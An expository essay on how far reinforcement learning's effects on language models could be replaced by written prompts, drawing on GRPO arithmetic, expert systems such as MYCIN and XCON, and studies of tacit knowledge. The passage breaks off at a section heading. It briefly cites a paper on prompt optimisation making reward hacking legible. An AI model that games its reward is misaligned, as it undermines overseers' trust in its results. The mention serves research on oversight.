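# How much of what reinforcement learning teaches a model can be written down as instructions

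## What it would mean to write down what a model learned

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program by scoring its attempts at a task. A scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the program to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. AI companies use RL on large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, to make them helpful to talk to and to teach them mathematics and programming. This training changes the numbers inside the model, which mean little to a human reader. But a language model also changes its behaviour in response to plain written instructions, which raises the question of how much of what RL teaches could have been written down as instructions instead.

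### How a model produces text, and what RL changes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The probabilities depend only on the text so far and the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that stay fixed while the model is in use.

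Pretraining sets the weights by having the model predict the next token across a very large body of text. Developers often then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers before applying RL. The *starting model* is the model just before a given RL run, and the *RL-trained model* is the model just after it. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task. When a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, the reward can be as simple as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a massive step in performance from late 2024 onwards, which came with reasoning models trained heavily on such rewards.

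Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common RL method. An example problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or by 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but six numbers (15, 30 and so on) are multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. A solver who forgets the overlap answers 53. The model's numbers below are invented.

The starting model writes eight rollouts. Two end in 47 and earn 1, and six end in 53 and earn 0. The average reward is 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.433. GRPO gives each rollout an "advantage", which is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation:

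- correct rollouts: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- wrong rollouts: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

The procedure then assigns each rollout's advantage to every token in it. Suppose that after "33 + 20" the starting model gave the minus sign a probability of 0.20 and the equals sign 0.80. The minus sign occurs there in the two correct rollouts and the equals sign in the six wrong ones, so the procedure shifts the weights to make the minus sign more likely and the equals sign less likely. After one update the minus sign might stand at 0.23. A safeguard in the method removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than about a fifth in one round, so any increase past 0.24 would have to come in a later round. The procedure then repeats these steps on thousands of other problems.

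Every token in a correct rollout gets the advantage of +1.73, including those in a pointless detour or an opening pleasantry. RL can therefore strengthen habits that had nothing to do with success, and these average out only over many rollouts. If all eight rollouts had been right, or all wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem. No step in this process produces a sentence about overlaps. "Subtract whatever you counted twice" is a fair description of what the model learned from the update, but a human reader has to write it.

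In November 2026, four researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, could work out what a neural network does by inspecting its weights. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, sorted their eight experiments by the strength of their evidence. Some rest on thousands of trials, others on three or four correct answers to toy problems. Determining what an RL run did to the billions of weights in a working language model would be much harder.

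A system prompt, the standing text a developer places before the user's message, changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Its tokens enter the same computation as all the others, so they shift the probabilities of whatever comes next. With the sentence about double counting in its system prompt, the starting model might give the minus sign a probability of 0.90 straight away. Deleting the sentence returns the probability to 0.20. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) calls what is stored in the weights weight-based knowledge and what is stored in the prompt prompt-based knowledge.

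### What can go into a prompt

The sentence about double counting is an *instruction*. It works through its meaning, so a paraphrase should work about as well. A *cue* triggers a behaviour by association, whatever it means. For example, a model that has seen the word "Solution:" above thousands of careful textbook answers may write more carefully after it, even though the word doesn't tell it to, and a synonym may have no effect. A *worked example* shows a solved problem from which the model can pick up the method, even if nobody has stated it.

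A model first converts each token of its input into a vector, a long list of numbers. Researchers can skip the tokens and feed in a *soft prompt*, a series of vectors they found by training. These vectors need not match any token in the vocabulary. If a soft prompt reproduces what RL achieved, the starting model evidently had the ability and needed only the right input. It remains open whether any words could serve as that input.

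### Four questions that people run together

Someone who asks whether a prompt could replace RL may be asking whether a sufficient text exists. The literal answer is nearly always yes, since one could write out all the answers to any fixed test. The question becomes interesting only if the text must fit in the model's input and help on problems that its writer never saw.

Such a text may exist even if nobody can find it. A person may write it, or a program may look for it by *prompt optimisation*, an automatic search for the text that makes an unchanged model score highest. A failed search is weak evidence that no such text exists, because the search may have missed it. A successful search shows that the text exists and can be found, but the result may be an odd string of tokens that raises the score without making sense to a person.

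The last question is whether the model can follow the text. Notes can be complete and clear and still do little for a model that uses them badly. In *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), Engram gave a model a fixed set of high-quality notes and an optimised prompt, then trained it with RL. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points across the company's benchmarks. The notes had not changed, so the untrained model was not making full use of them. Engram attributes the gain to better judgement about which notes to read and when to check them against primary sources. A better prompt might have conveyed some of that judgement, though the one used had already been optimised.

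### Two measures of success

The simpler measure compares scores. The *share of gain recovered* is

(prompted score − starting score) / (RL-trained score − starting score).

If the starting model solves 40% of a set of problems, the RL-trained model solves 70%, and the starting model with a prompt solves 61%, the prompt has recovered 21 of the 30 points gained from RL, or 70% of the gain. This ratio is unreliable when RL gained little, because if the whole gain is two points, a prompted model that scores one point higher by chance appears to recover an extra half of the gain.

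The other measure compares behaviour token by token. At each position in a text, the RL-trained model gives each possible next token a probability *p* and the starting model gives it a probability *q*. The KL divergence between them is the sum, over all tokens, of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*). It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ more. The *KL gap* is the average of this divergence over many positions in the RL-trained model's own rollouts. The share of the gap that a prompt closes is 1 minus the ratio of the gap with the prompt to the gap without it.

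The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no problems in two tokens: an opening word, either "Okay" or "We", followed by the answer. RL has improved its answers and, by accident, made it much more likely to start with "Okay". One prompt contains good advice about the problems. Another contains only an instruction to start with "Okay".

| | Opens with "Okay" | Answers correctly | Share of gain recovered | KL gap closed |
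|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| RL-trained model | 95% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Starting model with advice | 5% | 90% | 100% | 12% |
| Starting model told to say "Okay" | 95% | 50% | 0% | 88% |

The opening word contributes 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.95) = 2.65 to the gap. The answer contributes 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.50) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.50) = 0.37. The total is 3.02, of which the advice removes only 0.37. A developer who wants correct answers can ignore the remaining 2.65, but it matters to someone who wants to know everything that RL did to the model, including side effects that no benchmark tests. However, the KL gap doesn't distinguish between a dangerous habit and a verbal tic.

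### Why anyone would want the text

People can read a prompt before they rely on the model that uses it. Biddulph and Carroll regard this as an underrated benefit, particularly when a program wrote the prompt and no person chose its contents. A prompt is a single document that covers every case, and an editor can delete a line from it. The usual alternative is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This shows only one case at a time and may leave out what actually drove the answer, and finding a bad habit there doesn't provide a way to remove it.

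Written advice can also be given to other models, such as another company's or next year's, though they may follow it less well. A change to the weights fits only the network it was computed for during training.

### Karpathy's notes and Patel's saxophone

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, proposed in a May 2025 post that models should do much of their learning in text. Wang (2025) reproduces the post at length in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*. Karpathy wrote that pretraining is for knowledge and that fine-tuning, including RL, is for "habitual behavior". He argued that much human learning resembles neither, because a person who meets a problem works out what to do and remembers it fairly explicitly for next time. Language models cannot do this, and Karpathy compared them to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories, except that models have not been given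 a scratchpad.

The remedy, which Karpathy tentatively called "system prompt learning", has the same setup as RL, except that the model edits its system prompt, whereas RL adjusts the weights. His main argument is that a reward is one number, while a written review of the attempt can carry much more information. In the counting problem, six failed rollouts each receive a zero, but a single written comment could have identified the overlap. Karpathy thought that problem-solving strategies should not go into the weights "immediately/exclusively", but he did not want to store them only as text. He left open how a model would later turn its notes into habits, as people seem to.

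Dwarkesh Patel took nearly the opposite view a few weeks later in an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for jobs such as tidying transcripts, and he rated the results five out of ten. The models did not keep improving as his human editors did, however much he adjusted the prompt. He imagines a saxophone teacher who gives each student one attempt, sends the student away at the first mistake, and writes instructions for the next. That student must then play Charlie Parker without any practice. No student learns to play this way, however good the instructions become, because much of what a player knows is tacit. She uses it without having put it into words, and perhaps could not do so.

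The analogy covers two different failures. In one, the pupil has the notes but cannot carry them out. In the other, which Patel's example from his own work illustrates, the notes are incomplete. After compressing a long session into a summary, the coding tool Claude Code would undo an improvement that it and Patel had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it. That reason could easily have been written down, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, suggested in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* putting it in a code comment. Mowshowitz also doubted the saxophone case itself, because a user can supply hundreds of thousands of tokens of context, add tools, and send in the same pupil in the same mental state as often as they like. For Patel's writing style, Mowshowitz recommended a collection of curated examples. This seems the right answer to Patel's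 complaint about style, but it concedes something to him, because people use examples when they can't fully describe what they want in instructions.

Patel also thought RL was too clumsy, since nobody would build a training environment for each small part of an editor's job. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied under the essay that people probably learn on the job by something close to RL, because they notice whether something went well or badly and adjust. He thought models do this worse because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt, both of which are differences of degree.

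Neither man has changed his position much since. The Decoder later reported that Karpathy doubted RL as a long-term route but expected its use to "continue to grow substantially", and that he still named system prompt learning as a direction. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that RL is terrible but everything else is much worse. In 2026 he popularised the "LLM wiki", which AAIF, a Linux Foundation project, describes as a set of linked text files that the model itself maintains, with an index and a log of changes. A journalist at Platformer built one and found it the most useful of the year's experiments in desk work, though demanding to maintain. This suggests that notes are useful for storing knowledge, but it provides little evidence on whether they can teach a skill.

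Patel repeated the saxophone argument in June 2026, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, writing that he does not think a model can "accumulate new skills by passing yourself notes". He argues that what a model learns at work has to go back into its weights, partly because context takes up so much memory. By his figures, Meta's Llama 3 70B stores about 35 million times more information per token when reading than it retained per token from training. One method he favours trains the model to make the same token-by-token predictions without the record of a long session as it makes with it. This concedes more to text than the saxophone argument does, because the method works only if the model has already learned the right things from its context. Patel therefore objects mainly to short summaries and to the memory needed to keep the whole record, and much less to the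 idea that a model can pick up a skill from its input.

Patel has changed his mind about timing but not about learning. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, whereas earlier in the year he would have said it would take at least the better part of a decade. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he said GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, "but it can't be my video editor".

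## Expert systems: writing experts' knowledge as rules

Patel could not get an editor's judgement into a prompt. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers tried much the same thing with doctors, plant pathologists and computer technicians. They interviewed the experts, wrote what they heard as if-then rules, and had a program, called an *expert system*, apply the rules to new cases. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a book on one of the best-known expert systems, divides such a system into a knowledge base, which holds the rules, and an inference engine, which works out what follows from them. The engine contained no knowledge of medicine or plants, so any skill the system showed had to come from what people had written down.

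### How MYCIN reached a prescription

Researchers at Stanford University began work in 1972 on MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on which antibiotics to give a patient with a serious infection, often before the laboratory had identified the cause. Two Stanford physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, stated rules at each meeting, and Edward Shortliffe, a medical student, quickly built a prototype that showed them the results of their rules. The team had considered storing the knowledge as a network of linked concepts, but the physicians found rules easier to understand and criticise. The original system had 200 rules (Shortliffe, 1976, *Details of the Consultation System*). According to an editor's note, it had almost 500 by 1978.

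One of them, slightly reworded, reads:

> If the organism is gram-negative, is shaped like a rod and grows in air, then it probably (0.8) belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae.

Gram-negative bacteria do not hold the violet dye of a standard laboratory stain. The Enterobacteriaceae are the family that includes *E. coli*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true) that the expert supplied. Suppose the stain result is certain (1.0), the shape fairly clear (0.8) and the growth in air less so (0.6). MYCIN takes the lowest of these, 0.6, as its confidence in the whole "if" part, and multiplies it by the rule's 0.8 to get a certainty of 0.48 for the conclusion. If another rule supports the same family with a certainty of 0.5, the program combines the two as 0.48 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.74.

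MYCIN chose which rules to apply by working backwards from a goal, a method called backward chaining. Its top rule was roughly that if some organism needs treatment, the program should list the drugs that might work and choose the best. To apply this rule, it had to establish whether any organism needed treatment, so it searched for rules that could settle this. One of them covered organisms associated with significant disease. The program then had to establish whether the organism was significant, and another rule treated an organism from a normally sterile part of the body as probably significant. No rule could infer where the sample came from, so the program prompted the doctor to enter it. It worked out the organism's likely identity in the same way, using the rule above to narrow it to a family, before choosing drugs. Experts could add a rule without deciding where in the chain it belonged,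 because the program indexed each rule by the conclusions it could support.

### MYCIN against the specialists

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know the program's methods picked the cases from a county hospital's records. Five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries that MYCIN received. The researchers added the treatment the patients had actually received. Eight outside specialists then rated all ten prescriptions for each case, without knowing who had written them or that one came from a computer.

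| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" or "equivalent", out of 80 | Cases approved by most evaluators, out of 10 | Cases where treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of five faculty specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
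| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, on only ten cases, so the result supports the claim that it was as good as the specialists, but not that it was better. The evaluators also disagreed with one another. In one case, four would have given penicillin, as MYCIN did, and the other four rejected it.

Still, a few hundred written rules had matched the judgement of specialists in a narrow field. Yu and colleagues credited this partly to thoroughness, since the program never left out a rare disease. Five of the seven prescriptions that missed a treatable cause were for a single case of tuberculous meningitis. But MYCIN started from a written summary, after people had examined the patients and decided which findings to record. The trial did not test whether anyone could write rules for that part of a doctor's work. MYCIN never went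 into routine clinical use.

### The cost of getting rules and keeping them

In 1977 Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had promoted the use of such rules, called getting knowledge out of experts "the bottleneck problem of applied artificial intelligence" (quoted in Michie's 1985 *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*). Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, thought engineers could live with the bottleneck if it were equally narrow for every task, but tests at his Edinburgh laboratory convinced him that the more complex a skill was, the smaller the share of it experts could put into words. He believed that at most ten expert systems were making money. Michie had an interest in the matter, because his laboratory had developed software that learned rules from examples, and a commercial version was on sale.

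XCON, first known as R1, was among the expert systems that earned money. Digital Equipment Corporation let customers assemble a VAX computer from some 400 components, and technicians had to check each order for missing or incompatible parts and work out where everything went. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University learned the basics in a few days at the company, took home two manuals, and wrote a prototype of about 250 rules that could handle simple orders. He then gave it harder orders and showed the results to experts. McDermott recounts in *The Formative Years* that an expert who spotted a mistake could always describe the situation in which it arose and what the program should have done. The conversation usually brought up enough related knowledge for several more rules.

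McDermott had guessed that the prototype held about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had about 750 rules, so the true share was closer to a third, and the special cases had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task. The experts had not volunteered most of this added knowledge, but they could state it once they saw a wrong answer. This suggests that part of the bottleneck was the interview method, since asking experts openly how they do their job brings out much less than showing them a specific mistake.

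In a formal trial on 50 orders, the program made 12 mistakes, ten of them in details finer than the human technicians normally worked out. Undated lecture notes, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, credit it with handling 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy and saving about $25 million a year.

XCON kept gaining rules after delivery. Stephen Polit, who worked at Digital, reports about 1,000 rules by the time the company's own staff could maintain the system, and later 2,500. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, or about twelve every working day. Wright (1993) cites Digital's estimate that 40–50% of the product knowledge changed annually. XCON still performed well, but it was becoming harder to change, and Digital designed a new rule language for its successor.

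*R1 And Beyond*, by Polit, describes maintenance as probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital came to train its maintainers with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Much of the maintenance was needed because Digital kept releasing new components, not because the knowledge involved was tacit. A neural network trained on last year's catalogue would also have gone out of date.

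### What MYCIN's rules left out

William Clancey, who co-wrote the MYCIN evaluation, built a program called GUIDON to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. The rules turned out to be poor teaching material, and he explained why in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983). One rule excluded tetracycline for children under eight. The drug binds to calcium in growing teeth and stains them permanently, but MYCIN's knowledge base did not contain this explanation. The program could prescribe correctly without it, but a student who knows only the rule cannot judge when an infection is dangerous enough to justify stained teeth.

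The rules also did not state the strategy behind them. One rule about meningitis applied to patients who were over 17 and alcoholic. The age condition came first, which kept the program from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic. The rule's writer had used everyday knowledge about children but recorded it only in the order of the two conditions. The order in which a physician considers possible causes was also implicit in how the rules fitted together.

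Clancey could state both the reasons and the strategy once he looked for them, and he wrote the strategy as separate rules in his next program, NEOMYCIN. These gaps are therefore weak evidence that some knowledge cannot be written down. They show that a reader can get the right answers on ordinary cases by following a text that omits what they would need for an unusual one. A test made up of ordinary cases would not reveal the omission.

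### Soybeans: rules from experts and rules from examples

If experts find it hard to state their rules, a program can try to infer them from the experts' decisions. Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared the two approaches in 1980, using soybean diseases in Illinois. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, by Michalski, Davis and colleagues, describes the resulting system, which covered 17 diseases. It described each plant by 41 features that a grower could report, such as the month, the rainfall and whether the leaf spots had yellow halos.

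For one set of rules, engineers wrote down plant pathologists' explanations of how they made their diagnoses. The rules divided each disease's signs into significant ones, which counted for 80% of its score, and confirmatory ones, which counted for 20%. A plant with mildew on the upper surface of its leaves in an August of normal rainfall and temperature has all three significant signs of powdery mildew and one of the two confirmatory ones, so powdery mildew scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. Downy mildew usually grows on the lower surface, so the plant has only six of that disease's seven significant signs. It also has half of the confirmatory ones, so downy mildew scores 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.79. The program listed every disease within 0.2 of the top score, so it would list powdery mildew first and downy mildew as an alternative.

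For the other set, a program received a few hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed and searched for combinations of features that separated the diseases. The researchers then tested both sets on 340 cases.

| | Rules from experts' explanations | Rules induced from examples |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct diagnosis somewhere on the list | 96.9% | 100% |
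| No diagnosis given | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of alternatives per case | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The induced rules were clearly better at picking one disease. But the experts' rules listed the right disease in all but 3.1% of cases. In about a quarter of cases, they listed it but ranked another disease at least as high. Their weakness was mainly in how they weighed the signs, and the engineers may be partly responsible, because they assumed the 80/20 split for every disease. The engineers also chose the scoring formula and the minimum score for each set of rules by experiment. If they used the same 340 cases for this, both accuracies are somewhat too high.

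Clerical errors, such as a reversed sign, may also account for some of the difference. Marion Edwards later tried to rerun the experts' rules and could not reproduce the published results, although the public data turned out to differ from the original. In a 1991 note that Bloedorn passed on in *Soybean data explanation* (1992), Edwards pointed out that the experts' rule for one root disease called for below-normal rainfall, while all ten public cases of it had above-normal rainfall. For a leaf disease, the experts' rule and the induced rule had opposite rainfall conditions.

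Michie describes an earlier run of the experiment, from 1976, with 376 test cases. Rules taken from the pathologist Barry Jacobsen got 83% right, while rules that a program had induced from examples got all but one case right. Jacobsen then worked on his rules and raised their accuracy to 93%, which closed about 60% of the gap, before adopting the program's rules as his reference material. His first attempt had therefore understated what he could put into words, but even his improved rules did not match the program's.

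The winning rules were still written down, and a pathologist could read and use them, but they did not always resemble explanations. Under one branch of an induced rule, a plant has purple seed stain if its leaves are normal and its seeds are abnormal but of normal size, with no condition about the colour purple. Such a rule can separate the diseases in the collection very well but fail when a new disease damages the seeds without shrinking them.

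### Three explanations, and a reader with common sense

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, thought expert systems were based on a misunderstanding of skill. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart argued that people follow rules when they start learning a skill but not once they are experts. A learner driver changes gear at a speed the instructor has named, while an experienced driver changes gear without thinking about it. After thousands of cases, an expert sees a situation as similar to earlier ones and knows what to do. If an engineer insists on rules, the expert falls back on those she learned as a beginner, so the resulting system can be competent but not expert. Michael Polanyi had earlier described such knowledge as tacit, and the sociologist Harry Collins later distinguished several kinds of it.

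Jacobsen's 83% fits this account well, but MYCIN's score fits it less well. The induced soybean rules show that the account doesn't settle what text can do, because some set of rules may produce an expert's decisions even if she uses no rules herself. A defender of Dreyfus could answer that both MYCIN and the soybean system relied on a person to look at the patient or the leaf and describe it in the program's vocabulary, and that much of the expertise lies in that observation.

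The engineers' explanation was more practical. They thought rules could capture the knowledge but were too expensive to collect and maintain, and XCON's figures support this. The system was worth the expense for a large manufacturer with thousands of similar orders, but few other jobs offered such a return.

Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, believed that expert systems needed far more written knowledge. They broke down just outside their specialty because they lacked the common sense that experts never think to mention. In his example, a program for skin diseases is told about a rusty car and diagnoses measles. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write that common sense by hand in formal logic, hoping the system would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. By 2017, after over a thousand person-years of work, Cyc held more than twenty million rules and assertions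 but still hadn't reached that goal.

A language model avoids most of Lenat's difficulty because it learned a great deal of common sense in pretraining. Michalski and colleagues needed a weighting function so that a disease expected in September could still match a plant that fell ill in late August. A language model can read "usually September or October" and allow for this without one. It can also supply the reason for the tetracycline rule, which MYCIN could not. Instructions for a language model can therefore be much shorter than an expert system's rules, and a rule too vague for MYCIN to use may be good enough.

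Written instructions for language models share part of the engineers' problem. Models can now draft and revise rules themselves, so writing them takes less work. Facts that change still need updating, which is easier in a text than in weights. But XCON became harder to change as it grew, and a very long prompt may too. A language model may also read good advice and fail to use it, as Engram's model did with its notes, whereas MYCIN's inference engine applied every rule exactly as written.

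Dreyfus's objection holds up best, because a reader's common sense doesn't help with advice that nobody can formulate. An RL-trained model may be no better than Jacobsen at explaining how it does a task. But it can produce as many rollouts as researchers want, so they can try to infer the rules from examples, as the soybean program did. That program had a large advantage, because pathologists had already chosen the 41 features worth looking at. Nobody has a comparable list for proving a theorem or fixing code.

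## Human skills taught by words, by example and by practice

The idea behind Dreyfus's objection is best known from *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), in which Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote that people know more than they can tell. Most people can pick out a friend's face from thousands, but can't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. The police had partly got around this by letting witnesses choose from a collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features. Polanyi argued that the witness still has to match the pictures to the face she remembers, and she can't say how she does that.

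In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi used the example of cycling. A rider who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the resulting curve holds the bicycle up. For a given lean, the radius of the curve must grow with the square of the speed. At a lean of five degrees, the radius must be about 29 metres at 18 kilometres an hour and about 7 metres at half that speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and a child who memorised it would still fall off. But a computer with a motor on the handlebars could use it, so whether a text can convey a skill depends partly on who or what reads it.

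### Ryle's regress and a reply

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that some skill has to come before any instruction. He was attacking the view that acting intelligently means consulting a rule and then following it. People can consult rules well or badly. A chess player, for example, has to pick a maxim that suits the position and see how it applies. If doing this well required a second rule, using the second rule well would require a third, and the player would never move. She must therefore be able to apply some rule without consulting another. MYCIN's medical rules likewise had no effect until the inference engine applied them.

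Ryle's regress shows that not every skill can depend on instructions, but it does not limit what instructions can add once the reader has some skill. A pretrained language model can already follow many instructions, so the regress alone does not rule out teaching it the remaining skills in words.

In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson rejected the regress argument. They pointed out that people often act on facts without consulting them first. Someone who opens a door uses her knowledge that the knob turns, but doesn't recite it to herself. If people can act on facts directly, the regress never starts. On their account, knowing how to cycle is knowing that some particular way of cycling is a way for you to do it.

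They added that a cyclist must know this fact in a practical way. A spectator can point at a cyclist and think "that is a way for me to ride" without being able to ride. With this addition, their account gives little help to anyone writing instructions, because a person may have to ride to know the fact in a practical way. Ryle could accept everything they imply about what a child can learn from reading.

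### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

Harry Collins's classification in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) is more useful here because it separates the reasons people have not written something down. Knowledge is *relational* if people could state it but haven't, perhaps because they are keeping it secret, do not realise that the reader lacks it, or have never noticed that they have it. Better questions or more openness can reveal it. The everyday knowledge behind MYCIN's age condition was relational.

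*Somatic* knowledge is tacit because of the limits of human bodies and brains. The cycling rule has been in print for decades, but a rider can't calculate fast enough to use it. Collins suggests that she might be able to in very low gravity, where a bicycle would topple slowly. So somatic knowledge can be written down, but a human may gain nothing from reading it.

*Collective* knowledge belongs to a society. In a review of the book, Taber (2013) explains that Collins regards individuals as parasites on this knowledge. Cycling in traffic depends on collective knowledge because what drivers expect of cyclists varies between cities and changes over time. No list of these expectations would stay complete, and Collins thinks people acquire them only by living among others who have them. He also thought that this knowledge set humans apart from machines. Language models are at least a partial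 counterexample, since they have learned many social conventions from text that people wrote for one another.

### A laser that nobody built from the papers alone

Collins had begun his work on tacit knowledge by studying physicists who were copying a new device, the TEA laser. The laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970, sends a pulse of electricity through carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure. The hard part is getting an even discharge through the gas instead of a spark. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how the technique reached seven British laboratories. Collins interviewed scientists at all seven, and later at five North American laboratories involved in passing it on.

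Several people Collins spoke to had tried to build a TEA laser from written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even with access to unpublished reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser. One British group made what seemed to be an exact copy of a working model, could not explain why it failed, and gave up. Yet anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

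In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes a detail that the circuit diagrams for a laser did not convey. Builders who had visited another laboratory made a metal frame to hold a large capacitor close to the top electrode. Those with only a diagram naturally put this heavy part on the bench. The lead to the electrode was then too long, and its inductance, which opposes sudden changes in current, stopped the laser from working.

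Other instructions were stricter than necessary. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One group of builders found such precision impossible. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

"Keep the capacitor lead short" and "banister rail will do" are good instructions, but the builders did not have them because even the people with working lasers didn't know which details mattered. One physicist had four theories of how the laser worked, and they contradicted each other. At least in these examples, the knowledge was what Collins later called relational.

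Some of the omissions were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Papers that withhold details are a poor test of what words can convey. A fairer test was under way when Collins wrote. A new article had provided scale drawings, machining instructions and part numbers, and an American laboratory set out to build a laser from it. But the laboratory first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances, and changed the electrode material as a result. Collins did not yet know whether the laser would work.

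The delay can also be much longer. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that it took Western scientists until 1999 to repeat Russian measurements, made 20 years earlier, of how slowly a vibrating sapphire crystal loses energy. He blames the failure to pass on tacit knowledge for at least part of the delay.

If RL improves a model the way experience improved the laser builders, the gain will consist of many small habits, with no record of which ones matter. A prompt that omits one essential habit may then recover almost none of the gain, even if everything in it is correct.

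### One page of instructions for sexing chicks

Chick sexing looks like an even clearer case of tacit knowledge. Egg producers want to remove male chicks before paying to feed them. A professional sexer opens the vent of a day-old chick to expose a bump about the size of a pinhead and looks at it for half a second or so. Sexers sort about a thousand chicks an hour this way, with over 98% accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that sexers say they have no idea, in many cases, how they decide.

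Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, consulted Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. They gave him 18 published pictures of chicks' genitals and asked him to circle the part that mattered. Biederman, a psychologist who studied vision, had tried on and off for almost two decades to make sense of these pictures. After Carlson marked the place, the researchers saw that the bump there was convex in males and flat or concave in females. They drew the difference for Carlson, who agreed with it.

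They then wrote a one-page sheet for novices. It placed the bump just between or above the ends of two large lobes, and compared the male's to a ball or a watermelon and the female's to an upside-down pine tree or something flattish. The sheet also had two drawings of each sex, so it taught partly by example. First, 36 students and faculty members sorted the 18 pictures by intuition. About half then read the sheet, which took a minute, and everyone sorted the pictures again in a different order. Five professionals also sorted them.

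| | Correct, all pictures counted equally | Correct, weighted by how common each type is |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before reading the sheet | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after reading the sheet | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

Novices who did not get the sheet did slightly worse on their second attempt, falling from 59.0% to 54.1%, so the gain did not come from seeing the pictures twice. The instructed novices also came to have difficulty with the same pictures as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy across the pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

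The novices had not become better than professionals at the actual job. With a live chick, a sexer can vary the pressure until the shape becomes clear, whereas some of the pictures made a concave bump look convex. The test also left out speed and the handling of the bird. The researchers worked out their rule from the same 18 pictures they used in the test, so it might work less well on new ones.

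The novices still had much to learn by the standards of one hatchery in the 1960s, which paid sexers one cent for each correct chick and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. Sexers had to be right more than 97% of the time to earn anything. At the novices' weighted accuracy of 89.8%, a sexer would have owed the hatchery $2.67 for every hundred chicks. Professionals estimated that they had reached 95% after about two and a half months, but some needed several more years to learn the rarest types. Biederman and Shiffrar proposed teaching these types with an album of pictures that had the important features marked. That would be teaching by example again, because the simple rule about shape does not cover the rarest types.

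### Why the sheet worked and the laser papers did not

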